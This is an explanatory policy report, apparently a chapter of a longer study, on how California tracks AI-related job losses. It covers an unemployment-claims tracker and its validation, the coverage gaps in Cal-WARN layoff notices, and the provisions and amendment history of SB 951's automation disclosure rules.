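| October 2026 | 50,500 to 49,800 | 65,800 to 64,500 |

These rows don't form a single series. The October figures are seasonally adjusted, meaning statisticians have removed the ups and downs that recur every year, but the September figures are not, according to two footnotes. This is why the September update reports a "modest increase" in seasonally adjusted claims but lists unadjusted drops of 4.4% and 9.1%. The July and August figures are continuous with September's, so they are probably unadjusted too.

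The drop from 52,800 in July to 49,800 in October is therefore weak evidence about AI's effects, since some of it may be seasonal. The California Policy Lab reported no unusual change in any of the four months. The next release, on December 17, will cover November.

### A test on six employers

A finding of no surge is reassuring only if the tracker would have detected one, so Hyman and colleagues tested it on known layoffs. Using a list of technology layoffs, company statements and news coverage, they chose six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs and where they thought AI was a plausible reason. The layoffs took place between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned dates from WARN notices and counted unemployment claims from workers at those companies in the 10 weeks before and after.

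Before the layoffs, workers from the six companies filed a combined total of about 100 claims a week, which is consistent with normal turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high in the following weeks. A disproportionate number came from people in occupations with high observed exposure. After allowing for normal turnover, the researchers estimate that about 58% of the affected workers filed within 10 weeks. Confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing separate totals for each company.

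The test shows that a majority of workers in these layoffs applied for benefits, and quickly. One might have expected many high earners not to apply, because California pays at most $450 a week, which is only 15% of the pay of a software developer who had earned $3,000 a week.

The test is weaker evidence that the tracker can identify job losses caused by AI. Large technology companies employ many people in high-exposure occupations, so almost any mass layoff at one of them would produce a spike in high-exposure claims. The researchers did not run the same test on technology companies that cut staff for other reasons. If those layoffs produced the same pattern, the exposure scores would show what kind of workers had lost their jobs but not why. The researchers also chose the companies largely on the basis of the employers' own explanations. The report's conclusion that the tracker can "detect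 AI-driven job loss when it occurs" goes further than this evidence. In its answers to common questions, the California Policy Lab makes the more careful claim that the tracker can detect known episodes.

Finding a known layoff is also much easier than noticing an unknown one. For the test, the researchers looked up claims by employer and date, which users of the public tracker cannot do. In October, the statewide average of claims with high potential exposure changed by 700, which the California Policy Lab considered ordinary. Because the figure is a three-month average, a single month would need about 2,100 extra claims to change it that much. If 58% of laid-off workers file, that is around 3,600 layoffs in high-exposure jobs. A company that replaces 300 people with software would not stand out in the statewide figure, though it might in the data for a small region or industry.

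California's governor announced the tracker as a way to "monitor, track, and anticipate job loss". It monitors and tracks job losses after they happen. Someone who loses a job on October 1 appears in the data published on November 12, six weeks later. If the employer gave 60 days' notice, the EDD would have known about the layoff on August 2, more than three months before it appeared in the tracker.

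Hyman and colleagues describe claims as a leading indicator of broader layoffs, and a rise in one industry or region could precede job losses elsewhere. But their validation used claims around layoffs that had already happened and did not test whether a rise in exposed claims predicts later layoffs. The state agencies have not said publicly what rise in claims would prompt them to act. The Employment Development Department expects the tracker to show where people most need help with job searches, retraining or health coverage. Hyman told Route Fifty, in *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026), that the findings were an early signal and "not a call for any particular policy response".

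### Whom the tracker misses

Even in the six-employer test, about 42% of the affected workers had not filed a claim within 10 weeks. People may not know they qualify, may find another job quickly or may stop looking for work. Others can't claim, including the self-employed, gig workers, people whose immigration status disqualifies them, and young workers who haven't earned enough.

Hyman and colleagues cite the 30.3% share as evidence against the belief that AI-exposed workers rarely file. The share shows that many of these workers claim benefits, but it doesn't measure what proportion of those who lose their jobs do so. The 58% figure is better evidence of that proportion, though it comes from mass layoffs at six large companies. Workers who lose their jobs a few at a time may be less likely to hear about benefits from their employer or colleagues.

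Cutbacks in hiring don't produce claims either. Most of these omissions make claims understate AI's effect on jobs, so AI could be reducing the number of jobs even without a surge in claims.

### AI or the technology slump?

Technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic, when remote work was booming, and later cut back. Interest rates rose sharply from early 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Both hit graduates, programmers and people in the Bay Area, the same workers AI would hit. Jeffrey Wenger, a senior economist at the research organization RAND, told Route Fifty that disruptions left over from the pandemic probably contributed to the rise in claims, and warned policymakers against drawing strong links to AI.

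The timing supports him, at least for the start of the rise, because the average AI exposure of Bay Area claimants began increasing several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues accept that the 2023 surge probably reflects what happened after the pandemic. They find the later figures harder to explain this way because claims among graduates and in technology-heavy groups were still elevated in 2025 and in May 2026.

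National evidence points more strongly to other causes. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measures unemployment risk by dividing the number of people receiving unemployment benefits in each broad occupation by the number employed in it, state by state, from January 2015 through October 2025. Workers in AI-exposed occupations normally have a lower risk of unemployment than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, the risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off instead of rising faster.

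Frank and colleagues then compared the pattern with the federal funds rate, the US central bank's main interest rate. The advantage of exposed occupations shrank as the rate rose. ChatGPT's release seemed to have had a large effect when the researchers ignored interest rates, but once they accounted for them, the period after the release explained almost nothing more.

This seriously challenges reading the tracker's increases as AI job loss, but it does not settle the question for California. The state is one of the few, along with Washington and Alaska, where Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. They write that timing alone cannot rule out a contribution from AI there. They also divide the whole economy into just 22 broad occupational groups, and their data end a year before the tracker's latest release,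 a year in which AI systems became much more capable.

The best reason to suspect AI is that claims have stayed high, but there are other possible explanations. If the technology industry has grown since 2019, ordinary turnover would produce more claims, and the tracker, unlike Frank and colleagues' measure, does not adjust for that growth. The slump in technology hiring could also have lasted long enough to keep claims high. To separate these causes, Hyman and colleagues would need to know which companies had adopted AI and what they used it for, and unemployment claims do not include that information.

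## How well do layoff notices warn of job losses?

The number of workers listed in WARN notices tends to rise before unemployment claims do. But the notices cover only a small share of layoffs, equal to about 2% of initial claims nationally. They also leave out jobs that companies stop filling, which may be the main way AI is reducing office work so far.

Layoff notices have an advantage over benefit claims as the early warning that Newsom asked for in his order, because employers must file notices before a mass layoff and workers claim benefits only afterwards.

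### How early notices arrive

Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tested layoff notices as an economic indicator in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*. They collected almost 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers. Before 2020, almost two-thirds of the notices came 40 to 80 days before the planned layoff, many of them exactly 60 days before. The quarter of notices with the shortest lead times often came about a month or less before the layoff, and some employers filed on the day the layoffs began.

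Employers give less notice of layoffs when a shock is sudden. The median notice period fell to seven days in September 2001 and to about zero in March 2020, where it stayed until the autumn. Replacing staff with software usually takes planning, so employers should find it easier to give timely notice of AI layoffs than of layoffs during the pandemic.

A notice describes a plan that the employer doesn't have to carry out. Krolikowski and Lunsford count the workers listed in each notice in the month the employer files it, whether or not those workers later lose their jobs.

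### What notices predict

For 28 of the states, Krolikowski and Lunsford added up the workers listed in notices each month. They then estimated how well those totals predicted later unemployment claims:

claims this month = state's usual level + a × (workers in last month's notices) + b × (workers in notices two months ago) + effects of recent claims, unemployment and employment

For every additional 1,000 workers covered by layoff notices in a month, unemployment claims were about 270 higher the next month. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 30 to 500, and notices from two months earlier had no clear effect. Krolikowski and Lunsford call the effect small.

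The link with employment was stronger. After an extra 1,000 workers appeared in notices, a state added about 2,100 fewer jobs over the next two months. Average growth was about 2,600 jobs a month. The drop in job growth was larger than the number of workers listed in the notices, which suggests that notices rise when other employers in the state are cutting back too.

Layoff notices gave useful early warning in the 2008–09 recession. They rose sharply in October 2008, two months before layoffs rose in a national survey of employers and three months before unemployment claims from mass layoffs did.

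Krolikowski and Lunsford also built a national indicator from the state totals, after adjusting them for seasonal patterns and putting them on a common scale. They treated each state's total as the sum of two parts:

state's total = (state's sensitivity × national factor) + state-specific remainder

The national factor captures what makes notices rise and fall together across the country. To test it, the economists forecast the unemployment rate for each month from 2008 through 2019, with and without the notices, using only data from before each forecast. The notices barely improved forecasts one or two months ahead, but they reduced the typical error by 1% to 6% at longer ranges. In one model, forecasts made a year ahead were off by about 1.29 percentage points without the notices and 1.21 with them.

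Krolikowski and Lunsford describe these gains as modest. Many were only weakly significant, and the test period included only one recession. Because they didn't start collecting notices until 2019, they also had to assume that states had published earlier notices in time for the forecasts. The peer-reviewed version, *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss* (2024), again finds that changes in notices come before changes in claims, unemployment and employment.

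This is reasonable evidence that notices can help signal a recession, but weaker evidence that they could signal AI-driven cuts in California offices. If notices rose only in California, most of the rise would fall in the state-specific remainder, which the national forecasts leave out. The factor also tracked notices more closely in states with a lot of manufacturing. In an earlier version of the work, *Advance Layoff Notices and Labor Market Forecasting* (2020), the gain was in forecasts of manufacturing employment. Neither test separated notices by occupation, so the results can't show whether layoffs of programmers or customer service staff predict further losses in those jobs.

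California's layoff notices listed a median of 5,024 workers a month from January 2006 through November 2021. The average was higher, at 9,129, partly because of the pandemic. By comparison, the tracker recently counted about 50,000 claims a month just from workers in occupations with high potential AI exposure.

The smaller total could make a new wave of layoffs easier to see. An extra 1,000 AI-related layoffs would add a fifth to the median month's notices but would be hard to distinguish from the tracker's ordinary statewide fluctuations. But one large employer can have the same effect on notices. On January 1, 2003, United Airlines filed two notices in the Chicago area that covered almost 20,000 workers. Anyone looking for AI layoffs would therefore need to know which employers and occupations accounted for a rise in the total.

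### How many layoffs never produce a notice

Krolikowski and Lunsford estimate that notices cover about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs and discharges in the United States. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, puts the share at 1% to 6% of all layoffs. It found that the share peaked in the pandemic year and rose again in 2023.

Most of the layoffs missing from the notices are ones the law was never meant to cover, such as a restaurant letting one cook go, so mass layoffs and closures are a fairer comparison. Until 2013, a federal program called Mass Layoff Statistics identified these events from unemployment claims. The number of workers in notices was only about 10% of the number of claimants in that program.

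A 2003 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, helps explain why the share is so low. The GAO found that federal WARN applied to about a quarter of mass layoffs and plant closures. Employers gave notice in only about a third of those covered cases, so roughly one event in 12 produced a notice.

Cal-WARN should capture more layoffs than the federal law because it doesn't require a layoff to affect a third of a site's workers. The GAO found in 1993 that this federal requirement exempted many large layoffs. The state totals are consistent with that explanation. California has about a third more people than Texas, which relies on the federal law, but its median monthly total was more than three times as high. Differences in industry and in the years covered could explain some of the gap.

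But worker surveys give less reason to think broader state laws help. *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski, 2024) uses a national survey of about 45,000 people who had lost jobs because of closures, lack of work or eliminated positions. The share who received written notice at least 30 days ahead rose from about 9% in 1990–91 to about 20% in 1992–93, soon after federal WARN took effect. It then stayed near that level through the 2022 survey.

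Fallick and colleagues looked for a further rise in three large states that had passed their own notice laws and found no convincing one. They suggest that these laws expanded coverage only modestly. The state samples were also small, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

The 20% figure can't be compared directly with the 1.5% of layoffs that appear in notices, because the survey leaves out workers who expect their employer to recall them within six months and includes written notices that no law required.

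Some employers don't comply because they don't know the rules. In the GAO's 1993 survey, a third said they were unaware of or unclear about the federal law's provisions. Others may split up layoffs to stay below the threshold, or risk not giving notice because federal enforcement depends on lawsuits. Some employers also file when they may not have to. About 40% of the notices that Krolikowski and Lunsford collected listed fewer than 50 workers, partly because of broader state laws and partly because of confusion. Changes in the number of notices can therefore reflect changes in filing habits as well as in layoffs.

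Even with perfect compliance, Cal-WARN would leave out several kinds of cuts. Unemployment claims fill some of these gaps, but not all:

| What happens | Cal-WARN notice? | Unemployment claims? |
|---|---|---|
| A covered establishment lays off 60 employees at once | Yes, 60 days before | Likely, afterwards |
| It lays off 45 people, then another 45 two months later | No | Likely |
| A company with 40 employees closes | No | Likely |
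| A company ends its contracts with 60 freelancers | No | Rarely |
| Sixty employees resign over a year and the company replaces none of them | No | Rarely |
| A company cancels its graduate hiring program | No | No |

### Jobs that companies stop filling

Canceled hiring may account for more lost office jobs than layoffs do. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, examines how AI is changing the start of office careers. RAISE US is a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded to help workers adapt to AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

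Irwin and Brown (2026) estimate in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. The actual number is about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on that path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

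Unlike the drop of 700,000, the 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The drop is about 2% of white-collar jobs over three and a half years. Far more people than that resign or retire over such a period, so companies could have cut this many jobs without laying anyone off.

It is less clear whether AI is the reason. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Some of their evidence points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level workers was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But if those industries hired unusually many beginners during the boom, their recent figures would look low even without AI.

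If AI mainly reduces hiring, California could receive timely notice of every mass layoff and still miss most of the harm to employment. Officials might take a low number of notices as a sign that AI is having little effect. A hiring disruption notice, which lawmakers considered and dropped from SB 951, would have addressed this gap.

### What better data would cost

California could improve its layoff data in several ways, some of which would cost employers much more than others:

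| Change | What it would add | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the 50-person threshold, or add up layoffs over 90 days | Smaller and staggered layoffs | More employers would have to wait 60 days or owe back pay |
| Require 90 days' notice | Another month of warning | Up to a month's extra pay for workers the employer no longer needs |
| Count independent contractors | Cuts among freelancers | Employers would have to track and notify people who are not on their payroll |
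| Require standard occupation codes | AI exposure scores before the layoff | Some staff time, and coding errors |
| Require a follow-up report | The number of planned layoffs that took place | A second filing |
| Publish notices faster and in a uniform format | Slightly earlier, cleaner data | State staff and software |
| Match notices with unemployment claims | A measure of compliance | State staff time and privacy safeguards |

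A lower threshold would close the most obvious gap, but the experience of other states is discouraging. Fallick and colleagues found better evidence for longer notice. After New York raised its requirement from 60 to 90 days in 2009, the median notice period rose from close to 60 days to close to 90 and stayed there. Illinois, which had passed its own law without lengthening the notice period, saw no such increase. Requiring longer notice, as New York did, is therefore a tested way to get earlier data, though an expensive one for employers.

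The state could also collect layoff data without expanding worker protections, by requiring smaller employers to report layoffs to the EDD when they happen, with no 60-day notice or back pay. This would cost much less and reveal cuts that Cal-WARN misses, but it would give no advance warning.

SB 951 included counting contractors when it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that contractors differ fundamentally from permanent staff and that Cal-WARN does not cover them. That is a fair objection to giving contractors the same rights as employees, but a weaker one against asking a company to report how many contracts it ended.

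Adding occupation codes to layoff notices would probably provide the most information for the cost. Notices already list the number of affected workers in each job title, but companies choose their own titles, and "associate II" could describe almost any office job. If employers added a code from the federal government's standard occupation list, the California Policy Lab could give notices the same kind of AI exposure scores that it gives unemployment claims. It could then see which exposed workers were about to lose their jobs, including those who would never apply for benefits.

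The July version of SB 951 would also have had employers report occupations, but only for jobs lost largely to AI or automation. An employer would have had to decide what caused a layoff before knowing whether to report them. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also complained that AI-related layoffs would bring duties that did not apply to other layoffs of the same size. An occupation code on every notice would avoid both problems, but it would show only what kind of work was disappearing, not why. Employers would also make some coding mistakes, and a wrong code for 60 people would distort the figures more than one claimant's wrong choice from a menu.

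Faster publication would help some states more than California. Krolikowski and Lunsford left out 10 states because they could not get usable access to the data, and some smaller states published their notices months late. California's figures for November 2021 were available by the end of December. The state could probably gain more by clearly marking which notices revise earlier ones. Only some states do this, so the economists had to write an algorithm to avoid counting the same workers twice.

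Publication can also be too slow to be useful. The July version of SB 951 would have required the EDD to post summaries of certain notices and compile statewide figures every quarter. Quarterly figures would be a poor early warning, because a 60-day notice filed on January 2 runs out on March 3, four weeks before the quarter ends.

Matching layoff notices with unemployment claims would require nothing more of employers. For its 1993 report, the GAO compared mass layoffs identified from 1990 claims with the notices employers had filed. The EDD holds both sets of records, and Hyman and colleagues have already used them together for six companies. A regular statewide comparison would show how often California employers lay off large groups without notice, and whether the GAO's 2003 national estimate is roughly right for the state today.

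None of these changes would capture jobs that companies never fill. The EDD collects the state's payroll taxes, so it could search its employment records for employers whose workforce shrinks while few of their former workers claim benefits. But a smaller headcount would not show which jobs had disappeared or whether AI was now doing the work.

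## What does SB 951 add to California layoff notices?

SB 951 requires employers to disclose in a Cal-WARN notice when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the job losses, and to describe the work the technology will take over. It doesn't require any additional notices, so the disclosures will cover mass layoffs, closures and long-distance moves, but not jobs that companies stop filling.

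Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, a Democrat, wrote SB 951, which became Chapter 860 of the Statutes of 2026. The law amends sections 1400.5 and 1401 of the Labor Code, which contain Cal-WARN's definitions and notice rules, and adds a temporary section, 1402.7, about hiring.

Before SB 951, covered employers already had to send workers written notices of mass layoffs, whatever the reason. Some news coverage made the law sound broader than it is. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that employers would have to send written notices if AI was responsible for mass layoffs.

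### When an employer must disclose automation

The disclosure rule applies when an employer's use of AI or other automated technology to replace or automate jobs causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination "in whole or in substantial part". The cause matters only if Cal-WARN requires a notice, so an employer has to determine that first.

Whether a company must report layoffs caused by automation can depend on unrelated job cuts. A company that replaces 45 office workers with software and lays off nobody else is below the 50-layoff threshold, so it doesn't have to send a notice or disclose anything. If it also lays off 10 warehouse workers in the same 30 days because sales have fallen, the total is 55 and Cal-WARN applies. Automation caused most of those layoffs, so the company must report the 45.

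The law gives no percentage or other test for "substantial part". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), the committee proposed this wording in July to broaden the June version of the bill, which covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by technology. Under that version, an employer could have avoided disclosure by citing any second reason for the layoff. Employers now have to judge how much each reason contributed.

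The technology must also be "replacing or automating employment positions", which probably excludes some layoffs that people commonly blame on AI. The committee's analysis mentions Oracle, which laid off 30,000 people worldwide in March 2026 to help pay for AI infrastructure. A company that cuts jobs to fund data centers has not necessarily used technology to replace or automate those jobs.

Block, a payments company, is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut 40% of the workforce in February and wrote that AI tools, combined with smaller teams, had made a new way of working possible. Although that sounds like automation, an employer in Block's position could argue that the tools made the remaining staff more productive and did not replace anyone in particular.

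### What the notice must contain

For example, an insurer with 200 employees in Sacramento plans to lay off 70 of them on May 3, 2027. It is replacing 50 claims processors with an AI system that reads documents. The other 20 are salespeople who sell a policy that the insurer is dropping. The notice is due by March 4 and must include four new items:

| What SB 951 requires | What the insurer might write |
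|---|---|
| The statement "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top | The same words |
| The number, classification or occupation, and work location of the layoffs substantially due to AI or other automation | 50 claims processors, Sacramento office |
| The job functions of those workers that the technology will automate | Reading claim forms, checking them against policy terms, approving routine payments |
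| The specific category or type of AI system or other technology that substantially resulted in the displacement | A language model that extracts information from documents |

The job functions are probably the most useful addition. Cal-WARN notices already list job titles, but it is often hard to tell from a title what work someone did. If a local workforce development board knows that an insurer has automated claims checking, it can avoid steering people into training for the same work elsewhere. Researchers could also compare the functions in the notices with the AI exposure scores behind the tracker, which do not show what work a particular employer has handed over to AI.

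The usefulness of the descriptions will depend on how much employers write, because SB 951 does not require standard occupation codes or set a minimum level of detail. One company might list a dozen tasks, while another might write only "administrative support". Employers must give the type of technology but not the product or its vendor, which the June version of the bill would have required.

The list of functions is also a forecast, because the employer must name those that "will be automated". If the system performs badly and the insurer rehires 30 processors in the autumn, SB 951 does not require the insurer to correct its notice.

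The statement at the top of the notice could mislead some readers. The insurer has to notify all 70 workers, including the 20 salespeople, whose jobs are being cut for a different reason. The law doesn't specify whether an employer may omit the statement from notices to workers whom the technology did not replace. If all 70 receive the same notice, the salespeople will have to read further to learn that they are not among the 50 whom the technology is replacing.

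The insurer still has to include the federal information and the details that SB 617 added.

### How the law defines AI and automated technology

SB 951 defines AI as an engineered or machine-based system whose level of autonomy can vary. The system must "infer" from the data it is given what results to produce, and those results must be capable of affecting the physical world or a virtual one. Its objectives can be explicit or implicit. The definition matches one already in the state's Government Code.

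The definition depends mainly on the word "infer". It covers a model that has learned from past claims to flag new ones that look fraudulent, but probably not a payroll program that applies fixed rules written by a programmer.

SB 951 does not define "automated technology". In ordinary usage, the phrase would cover a payroll program, a self-checkout machine, or a warehouse robot that repeats the same movement. An employer therefore can't avoid disclosure just by arguing that its software is not AI.

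The drawback is that the state's figures will combine AI with older kinds of automation. Replacing 60 cashiers with self-checkout machines would count as a technology displacement, just as replacing 60 programmers with AI agents would. The EDD can separate the two only if employers describe the technology clearly enough.

SB 951 also refers to both "automated" and "automating" technology, and to both "technology displacement" and "technological displacement", without defining any of these terms. The terms in each pair probably mean the same thing. The law does not direct the California Employment Development Department to clarify them, create a form or adopt regulations, although the department could still publish guidance. It published its SB 617 guidance, *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026), on January 6, 2026, five days after that law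 took effect.

### What stays the same

SB 951 does not change Cal-WARN's coverage thresholds, 60-day notice period or penalties, Littler notes. An employer that has planned its automation for a year still has to give only 60 days' notice. The exemptions also remain, and the final law does not extend Cal-WARN to public agencies or independent contractors.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 partly because of potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law creates no separate fine for leaving out the AI information, so the risk to employers depends on how courts apply the existing provisions.

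Those provisions make an employer liable if it fails to give the required notice. They do not specifically address an employer that sends a notice 60 days ahead but omits AI's role. Laid-off workers could argue that an incomplete notice is not the one the law requires, and claim up to 60 days of back pay. The employer could reply that back pay is meant to make up for lost time to prepare, and that the workers had the full 60 days. Until a court decides, the employer could owe nothing or as much as one that sent no notice.

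### When the law takes effect

SB 951 should take effect on January 1, 2027. The chaptered text sets no operative date and has no urgency clause, which would have made it effective immediately. Without either, a California bill normally takes effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs it.

Giella reported on December 3 that the law would not take effect until July 2027, but nothing in the law's text supports that date. An employer that relied on it could send incomplete notices for six months.

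The text also has no special rule for layoffs planned around the new year. For a layoff on February 15, 2027, an employer must give notice by December 17, 2026, before the law takes effect. SB 951 governs the contents of a notice, so that employer probably does not have to include the new items. If employers give exactly 60 days' notice, the first layoffs with an AI disclosure would take place on March 2.

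### What the EDD must publish

The EDD must post a summary of the AI and automation notices on its website as part of its regular Cal-WARN reporting, and a statewide summary of technology displacements every quarter. The law does not specify what either summary must contain, so the EDD could publish a detailed breakdown by occupation and type of technology or little more than a total. The law also sets no deadline for posting the statewide figures after a quarter ends.

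Even a total would be informative, because the EDD also knows how many workers all Cal-WARN notices cover. It could follow over time the share of those workers whose employers attribute their layoffs largely to automation. The tracker cannot provide that share because unemployment claims do not record why an employer cut a job.

Section 1402.7 deals with hiring. By January 1, 2028, the EDD must report to the Legislature on how AI affects hiring by businesses, with findings for industries and occupations both statewide and by region. The report must include at least one of the following:

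- recommendations on whether and how employers should have to give public notice when they stop hiring because of automation
- trends in hiring demand across industries or occupations with different levels of AI exposure
- a summary of how businesses use AI and how it affects their hiring
- a summary of existing research

Because one item is enough, the EDD could meet the requirement without recommending anything about hiring notices. It could even rely mainly on published studies, which would be inexpensive but would add little to the research review that Newsom had already ordered from other agencies.

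Under the section, a "technological cessation in hiring" occurs when an employer permanently stops hiring or contracting for a particular occupation or position, at least partly because it uses AI or other automated technology. The definition applies even if current workers keep their jobs and total employment does not fall. For example, it covers an advertising agency that permanently stops hiring junior copywriters because of AI, even if the agency keeps the ten it has and hires ten data analysts. The definition is broader than the trigger for layoff notices, which requires automation to be a substantial cause.

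But the definition applies only to the EDD's report. Employers do not have to tell the department when they stop hiring for an occupation, and SB 951 gives the EDD no new power to make them answer questions about it. The business feedback that Newsom's order requires could help, but companies can decline to give it.

A lack of funding could also limit what the EDD produces. The department estimated that an earlier, broader version of the bill would cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). The final version should cost less because it has no separate hiring notice for the EDD to process, but it includes no appropriation.

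Section 1402.7 expires on January 1, 2029, a year after the report is due. The disclosure rules for layoff notices and the EDD's duty to publish summaries have no expiry date.

### Did the law come out of the governor's review?

SB 951 predates the Cal-WARN review that Newsom ordered in May. Reyes introduced the bill on February 2, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026). The Senate first passed it on May 20, the day before Newsom signed the order.

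After the order came out, Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* said that the bill "could overtake this directive". The law firm thought the LWDA might recommend broader triggers for notices or a disclosure about AI's role in layoffs. The Legislature adopted the disclosure without waiting for the agency's advice.

The Senate had passed a separate notice law for automation, but the Assembly replaced it with amendments to Cal-WARN (California Senate, 2026). The privacy committee had recommended this in July because two overlapping laws would have confused employers. Some employers would have been subject to one law, some to the other and some to both, with different duties toward different workers at the same site.

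Both houses approved the final version on August 31, by 56 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 10 in the Senate. The LWDA's recommendations were not due for another 11 weeks. The governor's separate research review had been due on August 19. Even if it arrived on time, legislators had only 12 days to use it, and the bill's main provisions were already in place.

SB 951 and the other new workplace laws share the May order's aims but did not originate with it, although the Governor of California presented them as building on it. The order and SB 951 both seek better information about AI-related job losses. The LWDA could still recommend changes to the new disclosure rules, such as a definition of "substantial part".

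Newsom attached signing messages, short letters explaining a governor's decision on a bill, to two of the other workplace bills, AB 1331 and AB 1883. It is unclear whether he wrote one for SB 951. In his public statement that day, he discussed AI and workers in general but did not explain how employers should apply the disclosure rules.

SB 951 is probably not the first state measure of its kind, although Newsom's office and the unions called the new worker protections "first-in-the-nation". Giella reports that New York began requiring employers to disclose AI-related layoffs in 2025, and that a Connecticut law linking layoff notices to AI took effect in October 2026.

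The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 951, praised the whole package as the country's strongest AI guardrails. It described SB 951 more modestly, as providing more information for workers and a study of hiring. Reyes called the bill an "important first step".

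## Which stronger notice rules did lawmakers consider and drop?

SB 951, as Senator Reyes introduced it in February 2026, was much stricter than the law Newsom signed. It required even very small companies to give 90 days' notice of AI layoffs, and it required a separate report to the state when an employer cut back hiring because of automation. Larger companies would have had to offer their other openings first to workers who lost their jobs to AI. Legislators dropped all of these rules between May and August.

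### How the bill changed

Legislators amended SB 951 eight times. CalMatters' Digital Democracy, a website that tracks the Legislature, has the text of every version. In this table, "AI" includes other automated technology, and "same" means no change from the row above:

| Version | Notice period | Layoffs covered | AI's role in the layoffs | Hiring disruption notice | First bid on other jobs | Protection from discharge | Penalties |
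|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 90 days | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever is less | Whole or substantial cause | When hiring stops or falls | Employers with more than 100 workers | Employers with more than 100 workers | Back pay for up to 60 days; up to $500 a day |
| March 26 | Same | Same | Whole or primary cause | When hiring for a job stops permanently | Same | Same | Same |
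| April 9 and 22 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | All employers, with an exception for cause | Same |
| May 14 | 60 days | 25 workers in 30 days | Whole cause | Same | Same, unless a union contract conflicts | Same | Same |
| June 22 | Same | 50 workers in 30 days | Same | Private workplaces of 75 or more, and public agencies | Same | Same | Up to $500 a day; back pay unclear |
| July 2 | Same | Cal-WARN's triggers | Whole or substantial cause | Workplaces of any size; fine of up to $500 a day | None | None | Cal-WARN's |
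| August 13 | Same | Same | Same | Workplaces of 75 or more; same fine | None | None | Same |
| August 21 (final) | Same | Same | Same | None; a state study instead | None | None | Same |

Accounts of the May 14 version conflict, perhaps because it used two periods. It used a 12-month period to define a technological displacement but required notice only if the displacement affected at least 25 workers within 30 days. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses both say it required 60 days' notice of layoffs that AI caused "in whole", which matches the text. The Senate passed this version on May 20, so neither house held a floor vote on 90 days' notice.

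In June, a cross-reference in the bill made it unclear whether back pay applied. For enforcement, the bill cited sections 1403 to 1407 of the Labor Code, but Cal-WARN's back-pay rule is in section 1402. The omission may have been a drafting mistake, and it stopped mattering on July 2, when the layoff rules moved into Cal-WARN.

The test for AI's role became narrower in March and again in May, then widened in July. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group had complained that "caused in whole" made the bill depend on "a fact that is nearly impossible to establish". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that AI would probably never be the only cause of a layoff. It responded by widening the test, which the business group probably did not want.

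### The case for a separate law, and against it

The California Federation of Labor Unions argued that AI is spreading faster than earlier kinds of automation and, unlike assembly-line machines, can be used in many industries at once. Even if AI's abilities were exaggerated, the federation expected employers to adopt it anyway and leave the remaining staff to work harder. It called the bill "a small, but crucial first step" toward collecting local data, so that the state would not have to rely on speculation and media reports. It said the bill would also give workers time to retrain and prepare for unemployment that could be long.

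The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of employers, said that economic growth depends on companies adopting new technology. It argued that the bill would regulate routine software decisions rather than mass layoffs. The Chamber pointed out that under the spring drafts, an employer might have had to give notice even if it reassigned every worker whose position was eliminated. The May amendments fixed this by limiting the notice requirement to eliminated positions "resulting in layoffs".

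The Chamber also objected to a second layoff-notice law on top of Cal-WARN. The unions replied that employers could combine the two notices in one document, which the drafts allowed. Combining them would have saved some paperwork, but employers would still have had to work out which law covered which workers.

### Ninety days' notice and smaller layoffs

The original threshold would have reached almost any employer, since it was 25 people at a company with 400 workers and only two at a company with eight. An eight-person accounting firm that replaced two bookkeepers with software would have had to notify the bookkeepers, the EDD and local officials 90 days in advance.

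This rule addressed a gap in Cal-WARN. In April, staff of the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement wrote that "it makes sense to apply these requirements to all employers", because businesses of any size can use AI. But they noted that small employers have limited human resources staff, and asked whether the bill should set a minimum employer size.

Longer notice could have cost employers up to a month's extra pay, but the penalties didn't cover the full notice period. Back pay was capped at 60 days, so an employer that gave 30 days' notice would have owed as much back pay as one that gave none.

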